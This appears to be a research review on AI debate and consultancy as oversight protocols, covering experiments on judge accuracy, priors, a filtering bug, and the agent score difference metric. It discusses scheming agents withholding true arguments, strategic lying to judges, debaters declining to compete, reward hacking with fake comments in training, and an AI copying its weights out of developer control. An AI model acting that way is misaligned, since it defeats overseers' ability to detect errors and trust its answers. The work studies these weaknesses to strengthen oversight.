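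None of these variants protects against an agent that needs only a few wrong answers to cause a catastrophe. Training would eventually discourage such answers, but perhaps too late. A scheming agent could also avoid ever producing good arguments for the truth, so that training had nothing to reinforce. Debaters could do the same, since nothing forces two copies of a model to compete. An agent might also become so persuasive that it could defend true and false answers equally well, which would remove the incentive Roger's argument depends on.

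### Does a trained persuader defend what it believes?

Later in 2024, while discussing Kenton and colleagues' results, Roger described the experiment he most wanted to see. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible and let it choose which answer to defend. They would check whether it kept defending answers it believed or learned to defend ones it thought were wrong because they were easier to argue for.

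A model might pass this test because ordinary training had made it honest and nothing had pushed it to change. Roger therefore suggested a stricter version, which adds a small bonus, ε, for wrong answers. The agent then has a reason to pick the right answer only when *c*_c > *c*_i + ε. Researchers could measure how strongly the protocol rewards honesty by raising ε until the agent switches to wrong answers.

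Roger also described a version that needs fewer resources and uses best-of-N sampling. The agent writes eight arguments for each answer and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. He considered this somewhat unrealistic because it gives the agent a perfect model of the judge. In his toy model with *e* = 0.1*s* and independent noise in every argument, this procedure would pick the right answer only about 59% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that can't predict the noise. A poor result with best-of-N therefore wouldn't show that training would fail.

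Arcadia Alignment, a research group, ran an experiment close to the best-of-N version in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and abstract puzzles. To leave room for improvement, the researchers picked problems that Sonnet solved at least once in eight attempts but no more than 60% of the time. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each solution by the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The researchers then calculated how often the selected solution would be right as selection grew stronger.

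On the abstract puzzles, from the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On the programming problems it lowered accuracy, even though the judge's confidence rose. Letting the solver write out more reasoning didn't prevent this, but adding a critic largely did. The same judge therefore rewarded correct answers on one kind of task and incorrect ones on another, which supports Khan's decision not to assume that *c*_c > *c*_i. However, there were only ten programming problems, and the wrong solutions were failed attempts at correct ones.

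The closest experiment that involves training is the version without a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model chose its own answers. It started out slightly less accurate than the judge, which solved 66.7% of new problems alone. The model's accuracy then rose to 72.6% and fell while its reward kept rising.

Roger's condition plausibly explains the decline in accuracy. Early on, solving the problem was a good way to convince the judge, so *c*_c exceeded *c*_i. Later, the fake comments in the model's solutions could make a wrong one look as good as a right one. Once both earn nearly the full reward, nothing keeps accuracy from drifting down. The DeepMind researchers say they lack a detailed explanation of the decline. They measured whether answers were correct, not whether the model believed them, so the wrong answers may all have been sincere errors.

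In the informal experiment with Qwen3-30B, accuracy also rose without a critic, though less than with one. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which also chose its own answers, became more convincing when it was wrong but hardly more accurate. Whether training makes a model more accurate or more misleading seems to depend on the task, the judge and how long training lasts.

The DeepMind researchers' attempt to make the model answer wrongly resembles Roger's stricter test, but they put the instruction in the prompt and left the reward unchanged. That reward discouraged wrong answers, so training removed the behaviour. With the weakened judge and no critic, this took about a fifth of the run. A bonus for wrong answers would have kept encouraging them throughout training.

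One experiment did measure what the agents believed, but it didn't train them. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, which have no agreed right answer. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, each question five times and took the most common response as the model's belief. They dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after rephrasing, which left 145 of 300. Each model then read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it and chose a side.

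In both debate and consultancy, the models tended to choose the side that suited the judge described to them, yet they were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Part of the explanation is that the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't play the described character. Training with this judge would have let the models learn which choice was rewarded more, and might have led them back to their own beliefs. Training with a judge who held the described views might have led them further from their own.

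Carro and colleagues (2026) list three studies that trained models through debate: Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the one with Qwen3-30B, and DeepMind's. The first assigned the answers, and the other two measured whether answers were correct, not whether the models believed them. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have run Roger's full test.

Such a test would need questions that the agent answers correctly when asked directly. After training, the researchers would count how often it defended the wrong answer before the judge, then ask it the same questions again outside the game. If it defended the wrong answer to the judge but still gave the right one outside the game, it would have learned to lie strategically. If it gave the wrong answer in both settings, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might have changed what the agent believes or only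 made it repeat the answer that had earned a reward.

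## What open-role experiments have measured

Most experiments in which agents choose their own answers have tested whether a judge notices an honest mistake. Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison, between open consultancy and a form of *open debate* in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other has to oppose it.

### Filtering the assigned dialogues

For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused dialogues from their assigned-role experiment, which had produced two consultancies for every question, one for each answer. Gemini Pro 1.5 had also answered each question directly, with the source text if there was one. They kept the consultancy whose assigned answer matched this direct answer and dropped the other.

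In debate, the researchers kept every transcript. They called a debater the *protagonist* if its assigned answer matched Gemini's direct answer, and the *antagonist* otherwise. These labels didn't change what the judge read or decided, so open debate has almost exactly the same overall accuracy as assigned debate. The labels let the researchers separate the debates in which the protagonist was right from those in which it was wrong.

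Gemini gave its direct answers with no judge to convince, so its wrong answers were sincere errors. It might have chosen differently if it had been trying to win over a particular judge, and the filter can't show whether it would have. The model that wrote the arguments had also been told which side to take, and the judges didn't know that the consultant agreed with its own case.

Kenton and colleagues scored the judge's verdict to learn what feedback an agent would get if developers trained it on those verdicts. If judges approve an agent's mistakes, that training could reinforce those mistakes. Scoring the agent's chosen answer, as Roger proposed, would only have reproduced Gemini's accuracy under direct question answering.

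### How often judges follow a mistaken agent

Gemini chose the correct answer on 88% of the questions where the source text was hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions where the judge saw the same material, and 71% of the questions with images.

In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether its chosen answer was right or wrong, so they scored well when it was right and badly when it wasn't. In open debate, they followed the protagonist less often. They were much better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones, because the antagonist had to argue against those too.

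On the tasks with hidden text, judges' overall accuracy was higher with consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both protocols, and weaker judges did better with consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate, because they care most about whether a weak judge notices when a stronger model is wrong.

The results for wrong answers come from fairly few questions. With 128 questions per task, Gemini was wrong on about 46 questions with hidden text, 102 without hidden text and 37 with images. If a judge rejected 30% of the wrong answers on the image task, the standard error would be about 7.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large difference between protocols, but not to rank judges with similar scores.

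### A bug in the filter

The first version of the paper reported lower accuracy for weak judges in open consultancy. In a comment on the results, Roger found it odd that, on tasks without hidden text, the judges did about as well with a consultant as they did alone, although the weaker ones would have scored higher by accepting whatever Gemini Pro 1.5 recommended. He thought the judges might be suspicious of the consultant, which would be reasonable because they couldn't know it was honest.

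His comment prompted the researchers to check their code, and they found that the filter had used the judge model's direct answer instead of the consultant's. With Gemma 7B as the judge, for example, the filter had kept the consultancies that defended Gemma's own answer. This probably explains Roger's observation, since a judge model will usually keep its own answer when the consultant argues for it. The bug made no difference when Gemini Pro 1.5 was the judge, because the same model was also the consultant.

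| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose direct answer selected the consultancies | The judge model's | The consultant's |
| Weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy, without hidden text | About the same as the judge alone | About the same as Gemini Pro 1.5 alone |
| Protagonist's win rate in open debate | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |
| Judge accuracy in open debate | Unaffected | Unaffected |

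The correction raised the measured accuracy of open consultancy, but it gave no further evidence that judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge who accepts right and wrong answers equally often can match *q*, the share of questions on which the agent chooses correctly, only by accepting every answer. The corrected results are approximate, but they suggest that the judges accepted nearly every answer.

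Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did badly when the consultant believed something false. He sees it as a way to find out what a model believes, so it can't reveal mistakes in those beliefs.

### Why an agent's own mistakes are harder to catch

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant defended a right answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. The researchers suggest this is because the questions Gemini gets wrong are harder than average.

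This is a selection effect, and assigned-role results can hide it almost completely. Let *r*₁ be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects on questions the agent would answer correctly, and *r*₂ the share on questions the agent would get wrong. Assigned consultancy measures the average over all questions:

rejection rate = *q* × *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *r*₂

Open consultancy measures only *r*₂. Suppose *q* is 88% and the judge rejects 32% of wrong answers on the first kind of question but 15% on the second. Assigned consultancy then gives a rejection rate of 30%, twice the rate for the agent's own mistakes. Even if the judge accepted all of those mistakes, the assigned rate would be 28%.

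In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, judges were about 17 points less accurate on the questions the model would have got wrong. The judges read arguments for both answers in every debate, so one-sided argument can't explain the difference. This is some independent evidence that these questions are harder.

Difficulty may not be the only cause. A model instructed to lie sometimes concedes, and a model that believes its answer has less reason to concede. The judge may also share the agent's mistake, especially when both come from the same developer, and so be easier to persuade.

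Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended their own beliefs. In consultancy, this was true whether the model had chosen its position or the researchers had assigned it. This suggests that a sincere error may be more persuasive than an instructed lie, even on an equally hard question.

But their judge's own views could account for part of this advantage. On a given question, the judge chose the same side in 77.7% of consultancies, regardless of who argued or for which side. If the consultants and the judge tended to hold the same views, a consultant defending its own belief would often have been arguing for what the judge already believed. The experiment also can't show how well a judge would detect factual mistakes, because the questions had no agreed right answer.

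### When the ranking of protocols flips

The share of right answers, *q*, can change which protocol looks better even if the judge behaves the same way. If *a* and *b* are again the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer, accuracy in consultancy is *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*). Assigned consultancy usually fixes *q* at one half, while in open consultancy *q* depends on the agent.

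If a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, and an agent chooses correctly 88% of the time, assigned consultancy is 60% accurate and open consultancy is 83% accurate. If debate is 75% accurate on the same questions, it is 15 points more accurate than assigned consultancy and 8 points less accurate than open consultancy.

Open consultancy and debate are equally accurate when 0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.75, which gives *q* = 75%. In general, if debate has accuracy *D* and *a* + *b* is greater than 1, the ranking flips at:

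*q* = (*D* + *b* − 1) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

This calculation assumes that the judge accepts 70% of wrong answers on every kind of question. That rate, *b*, should be higher in open consultancy, because an agent's own mistakes fall on harder questions. If *b* is 85%, the flip point rises to 80%.

| Agent chooses correctly | Open consultancy, judge accepts 70% of wrong answers | Open consultancy, judge accepts 85% of wrong answers |
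|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 53% |
| 71% | 73% | 68% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 78% | 75% |
| 84% | 80% | 78% |
| 88% | 83% | 81% |

With *q* at 88%, the rise in *b* lowers accuracy by only about two points, because the agent is seldom wrong. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a judge catches mistakes.

The percentages other than 50%, 75% and 80% in the first column are Gemini's rates on the three types of task. The rest of the table is hypothetical. Debate would not stay at 75% across those tasks, because questions that are harder for the agent are often harder for a debate judge too.

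If the agent gets 12 of 100 questions wrong and *b* is 85%, the consultancy judge accepts about 10 of the 12 mistakes and rejects about 9 of the 88 right answers. A debate judge with 75% accuracy makes 25 errors. If this judge accepts 6 of the agent's mistakes, the other 19 errors are rejections of right answers. Debate then prevents about four mistaken approvals but adds about ten mistaken rejections.

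Rejecting ten right answers to avoid accepting four wrong ones is a bad trade for a user who wants as many correct answers as possible, but it may be worthwhile in training. Elasky and colleagues argue that rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. This seems to understate the harm of rejections, since a model that rarely gets credit for right answers also learns less from them. Even so, accepting the four wrong answers may do more harm than rejecting the ten right ones.

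### People with an unreliable assistant

In the same example, a judge who accepts everything scores 88%, more than with either protocol. To beat this, a judge has to correct more mistakes than they introduce by rejecting right answers:

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*) > *q* × (1 − *a*)

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which participants chatted with an unreliable language model while answering exam questions from MMLU and reading questions from QuALITY, the latter under a time limit. They scored substantially higher than the model alone and than they did without help.

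The experiment by Bowman and colleagues resembles open consultancy because the assistant chose its own wrong answers. They used tasks that specialists can do but that neither the model nor unaided participants can do reliably. This design, called *sandwiching*, uses a model whose ability falls between that of its users and that of experts. It lets researchers test whether non-experts can get better results with a model than the model gets alone.

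Participants could have beaten the model without being good at questioning it. Suppose they accept its answers except when they know better, and they know better on a share *k* of its mistakes. Their accuracy is then:

*q* + *k* × (1 − *q*)

This is higher than *q* whenever *k* is above zero. Recchia and colleagues suspected deference of this kind in data from a 2022 experiment. The strategy works as long as people know some things the model doesn't, but it offers little protection against a system whose few remaining mistakes are about things its users don't know either.

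Human judges may also do worse after developers train a model on human approval. This happened with Wen and colleagues' question-answering model, which chose its own answers. Results with agents without this training, such as Kenton and colleagues' consultants, may therefore overstate how well judges would catch the mistakes of an agent trained to win approval.

### A critic who is free to agree

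In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, the antagonist has to attack even a correct answer. They suggested letting both debaters choose their answers freely, so that both could defend the same one, and thought this might improve judge accuracy further.

Elasky and colleagues tested an open-role protocol in 2026. One agent, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. A critic reads it and decides whether to agree. Each argues for its own view, and both can be right. The judge sees the problem and the solution and decides whether the solution is correct. In open consultancy, the baseline, the judge hears only from the proposer.

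The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Working alone, the agents solved 60% to 74% of these problems, so the judges saw many more sincere errors than in Kenton and colleagues' text tasks.

Their measure, *macro-F1*, is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of solutions deserving that verdict that receive it.

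| Task | Agent | Judge | Agent alone | Judge alone | Macro-F1 gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
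| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, though it remained significant.

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while they rejected right ones at roughly the same rate. A critic who is allowed to agree therefore seems to avoid much of the harm done by one who must always object. However, the comparison with Kenton and colleagues is loose because the tasks, the models and the question put to judges all differ.

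A critic that is free to agree or disagree can endorse a wrong solution, and most of the critics' errors were of this kind. The judge then hears two agents agree on a wrong answer, whereas a critic assigned to oppose the solution would at least have looked for a flaw. This matters most when the proposer and the critic are copies of one model, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

Debate failed in the two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves when there was a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts reviewed by Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss-20B had verified the solution in 67% to 82% of cases in two versions of consultancy, but in 16% to 31% with a critic. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

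Some judges were too trusting before they saw any argument, but Claude Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct solutions. With debate, the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more correct solutions. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's first message gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases as they did after the agents exchanged replies.

The explanation based on the critic's ability is tentative because there were only five pairings. The two failures also involved less capable models than the successes, so it is hard to separate the critic's ability from general capability.

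### Choosing an answer to suit the judge

The agents in these experiments tried to choose the correct answer. An agent trying to win the judge's approval might choose differently. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, models often took the side that suited the judge described to them, but they rarely abandoned their own view when no judge was described.

The protocol also affected their choices. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often in consultancy, where nobody would challenge them, while GPT-4o and o3 did so more often in debate. If factual questions produce the same pattern, *q* depends on the protocol as well as the model, and the same agent may choose correctly more often in one protocol than in the other. Kenton and colleagues' filter can't detect this because it uses the same direct answers for both protocols.

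Recent studies with human judges, including the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, have mostly kept assigning roles to both debaters and consultants. These studies show how people respond to advocates told which side to argue. Their average results can't be used to work out how people would respond to the models' own mistakes, because models would make those mistakes only on particular questions.

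Researchers could get a first estimate without recruiting more human judges. They could ask each model the original questions directly, keep the consultancies in which it had defended its own answer, and see how often the judges accepted that answer when it was wrong. If a model made few mistakes, the estimate would be imprecise, and a larger study would need more questions that the model gets wrong.

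## How the judge's expectation of lying changes the result

Sorting old consultancies by the model's own answers changes which verdicts count, but not how often the judges expected the consultant to be wrong. A judge who expects the consultant to be wrong half the time has good reason to doubt an argument that would be convincing from a consultant who is nearly always right. Statisticians call this expectation, held before the judge reads the argument, the *prior*.

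### One argument, two priors

Bayes' rule determines how far an argument should move a judge:

odds that the answer is right, after the argument = odds before the argument × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a kind of argument appears for right answers, divided by how often it appears for wrong ones. Suppose consultants offer a precise, relevant quotation twice as often for right answers as for wrong ones, so the ratio is 2. If half of all consultants are wrong, such a quotation raises the odds that the answer is right from 1:1 to 2:1, and the judge should be 67% confident in it. If only one in ten is wrong, the odds rise from 9:1 to 18:1, and the judge should be 95% confident.

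The prior also affects how many lies the judge catches. Suppose consultants find such a quotation for two thirds of right answers and one third of wrong ones, so a missing quotation halves the odds that the answer is right. A judge who starts at 50% confidence then drops to 33% and rejects the answer, while one who starts at 90% drops only to 82% and accepts it. The first judge rejects 67% of wrong answers and the second rejects none, although the second has higher overall accuracy (90%, compared with 67%). At prior odds of 9:1, a judge should reject an answer only if the argument is more than nine times as typical of wrong answers as of right ones.

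A rejection rate measured with equal assignment may therefore not carry over to an agent that is usually right, even if the questions and arguments stay the same. Mistaken expectations also lower the judge's score. In this example, a judge who expects the consultant to be wrong half the time, when it is wrong only a tenth of the time, scores 67% but would have scored 90% by accepting everything. A judge who makes the opposite mistake accepts everything and scores 50% instead of 67%.

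### What model judges expect

Language models used as judges may, by default, agree with the consultant too often for an experiment that assigns positions. In tests by Arnesen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, even before they trained the consultant to win. Because the consultant was assigned right and wrong answers equally often, the judge must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong ones, and more if it rejected any right ones. Arnesen and colleagues also note that the model judge used by Khan and colleagues agreed with its strongest consultants over 90% of the time, which means it accepted at least 80% of their wrong answers.

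Arnesen and colleagues attribute the judge's excessive agreement with consultants to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained with RLHF to agree with the user. But a judge would also agree too often if it expected consultants to be about as reliable as an ordinary chatbot, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

This judge was also overconfident. When asked for a probability, it gave values close to 0% or 100%. Its confidence was going to be the training reward, so it needed to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers given a 70% chance should turn out right about 70% of the time.

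Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts of human judges in the debates and consultancies of Michael and colleagues and of Khan and colleagues. Those judges had faced consultants who defended wrong answers about half the time. The researchers trained the model to write out its confidence, but got better results from the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name when choosing a winner. On transcripts not used in training, the new judge was more accurate and better calibrated for both debate and consultancy.

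If a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, a calibrated judge should on average be 50% confident in the consultant's answer. The fine-tuned judge sided with the first version of the Llama consultant only 36% of the time, so it was probably too suspicious. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this happened because the judge had learned from consultancies by humans and GPT-4-Turbo, while the smaller Llama model argued less skilfully or just differently. A judge calibrated on one group of consultants may therefore misjudge another, even if both groups are wrong equally often.

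Roger noticed that the weaker judges in Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy results would have scored higher by trusting the consultant. This was no longer true after the researchers fixed the filtering bug, because the corrected results showed that the judges already accepted nearly every answer.

Kenton and colleagues never told the judges when a consultant was defending its own answer, so their results can't show how a judge would react to knowing this. By Bayes' rule, a judge who knew and thought the consultant capable should trust it more, and would probably catch even fewer of its mistakes.

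### People who know the assistant is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with human judges in work published at the AAAI conference in 2026. For their main experiment, they recruited 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery, and translation into the constructed language Lojban. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 incorrectly. The participants knew only that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

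For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option without help. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI, they gave final estimates. A randomly chosen half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The list didn't help. Participants with it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19), and accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues planned the experiment to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller one. Specialists who reviewed the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the research questions in them were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

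During their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so they didn't ignore the evidence altogether. But judges who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers as they learn more, at least when confidence is measured in log odds. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

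Participants' written explanations support this. Many said they had become more confident because they found nothing against GPT-4's answer, but a layperson's failed search should be weak evidence. If people fail to find a contradiction for 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a failed search should raise their confidence only from 75% to 77%. Another participant found the legal research inconclusive and sided with the AI because it is right more often than not, which is a sensible use of the prior but provides no oversight of the answer.

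The evidence for confirmation bias comes from only 12 wrong answers. GPT-4 may have been wrong on exactly the questions where the information a layperson can find online is misleading. In that case, even an unbiased researcher could have become more confident in the wrong answer.

The researchers ran the experiment in two waves, and in the second they offered a $15 bonus for most correct answers. Confidence in wrong answers still rose. In the first wave, participants with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% and 74%, p = 0.027), but in the second there was no significant difference.

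Recchia and colleagues also had ten people do the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. This group scored 73%, about the same as the others, and its two best members outperformed all 106 participants in the main experiment. The group was small and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-4's answers added little to 20 minutes of searching.

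### Why the researchers didn't assign answers at random

Recchia and colleagues acknowledge the advantages of an equal split of right and wrong answers, but they wanted to test whether people get worse at checking a model when they know it is usually right. An equal split can't test this, because people wouldn't have that trust in a consultant that is wrong half the time. They also wanted people to evaluate the model's own answers, since a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for a lie it was assigned.

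The researchers' design resembles open consultancy as Kenton and colleagues used it, with no training to make the agent more convincing. This design makes the results for wrong answers less precise, because only a quarter of the questions were answered incorrectly. The researchers also told everyone the same thing about GPT-4's reliability, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that information. To measure that effect, they would have to show the same answers to randomly assigned groups and tell each group a different error rate.

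A preliminary experiment suggests that reading arguments for both sides can reduce deference. The 192 participants each answered four questions on similar subjects after chatting with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that itself answered three of the four correctly. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 75% |
| Participants who only chatted with it | 69% |
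| Participants who first read arguments for both options | 73% |

The group that only chatted did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003). The other group's shortfall wasn't significant, but neither was the difference in improvement between the two groups. Participants who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. This last result comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance.

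The group that deferred more gave better probability estimates overall, because the model was usually right. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge can detect mistakes. For example, a judge who assigned 75% to every answer from this model would be perfectly calibrated without reading any of its arguments.

In 20 of the 72 conversations where participants overcame a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 argued for the right option during the chat, even though it had chosen the wrong one when asked directly beforehand. In most of the others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together what the model told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a competent deceiver or a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

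Recchia and colleagues also suggest that trust can affect judges who never hear the model's answer. If people can guess what a model would claim, the guess may influence them before any debate begins. For example, someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its goals may start out inclined to believe it because it is usually right about other things. They call this an *implicit consultancy effect* and propose that researchers show judges the model's usual answer first, then test whether the protocol can still correct the judges.

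### Training a judge on an agent that chooses

As Roger pointed out, a judge trained on an agent that usually picks the right answer may learn to accept every answer the agent picks. Its scores would then no longer help to train the agent.

The quotation example shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the agent's reward is the judge's confidence in its answer, and the agent finds a good quotation for two thirds of right answers and one third of wrong ones. The last column shows how much more reward the agent gets, on average, for defending a right answer than for defending a wrong one.

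| Share of answers the judge expects to be right | Confidence with the quotation | Confidence without it | Extra reward for the truth, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 11.1 |
| 75% | 86% | 60% | 8.6 |
| 90% | 95% | 82% | 4.3 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.5 |

The evidence is equally informative in every row. But with a 99% prior, a lie earns the agent only half a point less than the truth on average, and small errors in the judge's scores could easily hide that difference. If the reward were the judge's verdict instead of its confidence, the truth would earn nothing extra even with a 75% prior, because the judge would accept every answer.

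Roger's remedy in *Open consultancy* was to train the judge with randomly assigned answers and have it score every argument as if the agent's answer had also been randomly assigned. The reward then stays as shown in the first row, no matter how reliable the agent becomes.

In principle, developers could remove the prior afterwards instead. In log odds, the judge's confidence is the sum of two parts:

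log odds after the argument = log odds before it + ln(likelihood ratio)

Subtracting the first part on the right leaves only the effect of the argument. But the judge would have to reliably report the difference between 98.0% and 99.5%, and untrained GPT-4-Turbo was least trustworthy near 0% and 100%. A judge that has learned to expect 99% also gains little by reading closely. Roger's method avoids both problems by giving the judge a reason to evaluate every argument.

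The judge's training has to carry over from assigned answers to chosen ones. A judge might learn to recognise the half-hearted arguments of a model told to defend a lie, then miss a sincere error or a lie the agent chose because it is easy to defend. The fine-tuned judge's unusual suspicion of the Llama consultant shows that even a change of model can make a judge less well calibrated.

People may also find it hard to ignore what they know about an agent's record. In his reply to Roger, Julian Michael expected that keeping judges attentive would become a practical problem once a model was reasonably trustworthy. He suggested concentrating supervision on cases where the model makes mistakes, which would bring the share of wrong answers judges see back towards one half. Developers would first need a way to find those cases. They could look for disagreement between several of the model's own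 answers, but this would miss any mistake the model makes consistently.

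## Scoring a protocol without assuming how often the agent lies

Judge accuracy depends on how often the agent is wrong, and nobody knows how often a future system will choose to lie. In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed a score that doesn't depend on this rate. It compares the reward an agent would get for defending the right answer with the reward for defending the wrong one.

### A useless protocol with high accuracy

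The case against scoring protocols by judge accuracy rests on OpenTrust, a protocol whose judge accepts whatever answer the agent chooses to defend. Its accuracy would be over 90% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that figure reflects Claude's earlier training. The protocol gives the agent no reason to keep telling the truth, because the judge would accept a wrong answer just as readily.

Something similar happened by accident in an experiment in *When does debate help a weak judge*. In consultancy, Claude Opus 4.6 defended its own solutions to a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed every time. The judge's accuracy was therefore 60.8%, the same as the share of the consultant's solutions that were correct.

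### The agent score difference

To calculate the new score, researchers run a protocol twice on each question. In one run they tell the agent to defend the right answer, and in the other the wrong one. Let *p*_true be the probability the judge gives to the right answer after the agent has defended it, and *p*_false the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after the agent has defended that. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is:

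ASD = ln *p*_true − ln *p*_false

These probabilities are similar to *a* and *b*, the judge's chances of accepting a right and a wrong answer, but they also reflect how confident the judge was.

If the judge assigns a probability of 80% to a right answer the agent defends and 60% to a wrong answer it defends, ASD is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. The agent scores higher by being honest when ASD is positive, and by lying when it is negative. OpenTrust has an ASD of zero, because *p*_true and *p*_false are both 1. A judge who gives every answer 10% also has an ASD of zero, although it would reject every lie.

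### From a difference in reward to a choice

ASD measures an incentive. To predict what an agent would do, researchers also need to know how strongly it responds to incentives. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a *softmax* rule, which makes the better-paid option more likely without making it certain. With *S*_true and *S*_false as the agent's scores for defending each answer, and *T* as a number called the temperature:

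chance of defending the truth = e^(*S*_true/*T*) / (e^(*S*_true/*T*) + e^(*S*_false/*T*)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/*T*))

At a high temperature, the agent hardly notices the difference in reward. At a low one, it almost always takes the better-paid side.

The *expected agent score* is the average of the two scores, weighted by how often the agent would choose each side. It is high when the judge tends to believe whatever the agent defends, so it measures persuasiveness, much like the average win rate.

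The next table applies these formulas to the judge with probabilities of 80% and 60%.

| Temperature | Chance of defending the truth | Expected agent score | Judge's average probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 50% | −0.37 | 60% |
| 1 | 57% | −0.35 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 95% | −0.24 | 78% |
| Close to zero | 100% | −0.22 | 80% |

The first row describes ordinary consultancy with random assignment. The last describes the agent in Roger's *Open consultancy*, which has learned which answer earns more and always defends it. One formula therefore covers random assignment, strategic choice and everything in between. The judge behaves the same way in every row, and only the agent's share of right answers changes.

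The softmax rule does make an assumption about the agent, however, because it starts from an agent with no preference for either side. In a common model of reinforcement learning, training maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The result is then:

odds of defending the truth after training = odds before training × e^(ASD/*T*)

Here *T*, the temperature, is the weight of the penalty. With an ASD of 0.29 and a temperature of 0.1, training multiplies the odds that the agent defends the truth by about 18. An agent that began at 50% ends at 95%, as in the table. A scheming agent that began at 1% would end at 15%, and would need a bigger incentive or a lower temperature to become honest. ASD is the same for both agents, so researchers can report it without guessing which one they will face.

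Averaging ASD across questions can also overstate how often an agent would be honest. Suppose ASD is 2 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half, for an average of 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax rule turns that average into a 99% chance of honesty. But an agent that can tell the two kinds of question apart would lie on the second kind, so it would be honest only 50% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst values of ASD as well as the average, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses might let an AI system copy its own weights out of a developer's control.

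### When ASD is accuracy under another name

A practical drawback of the logarithm is that ASD becomes very large when the judge gives a wrong answer a probability close to zero, because ln *p*_false is then a large negative number. In a set of 100 questions, a single question with *p*_true at 1 and *p*_false at one in a million adds 0.14 to the average, about half of the 0.29 in the earlier example.

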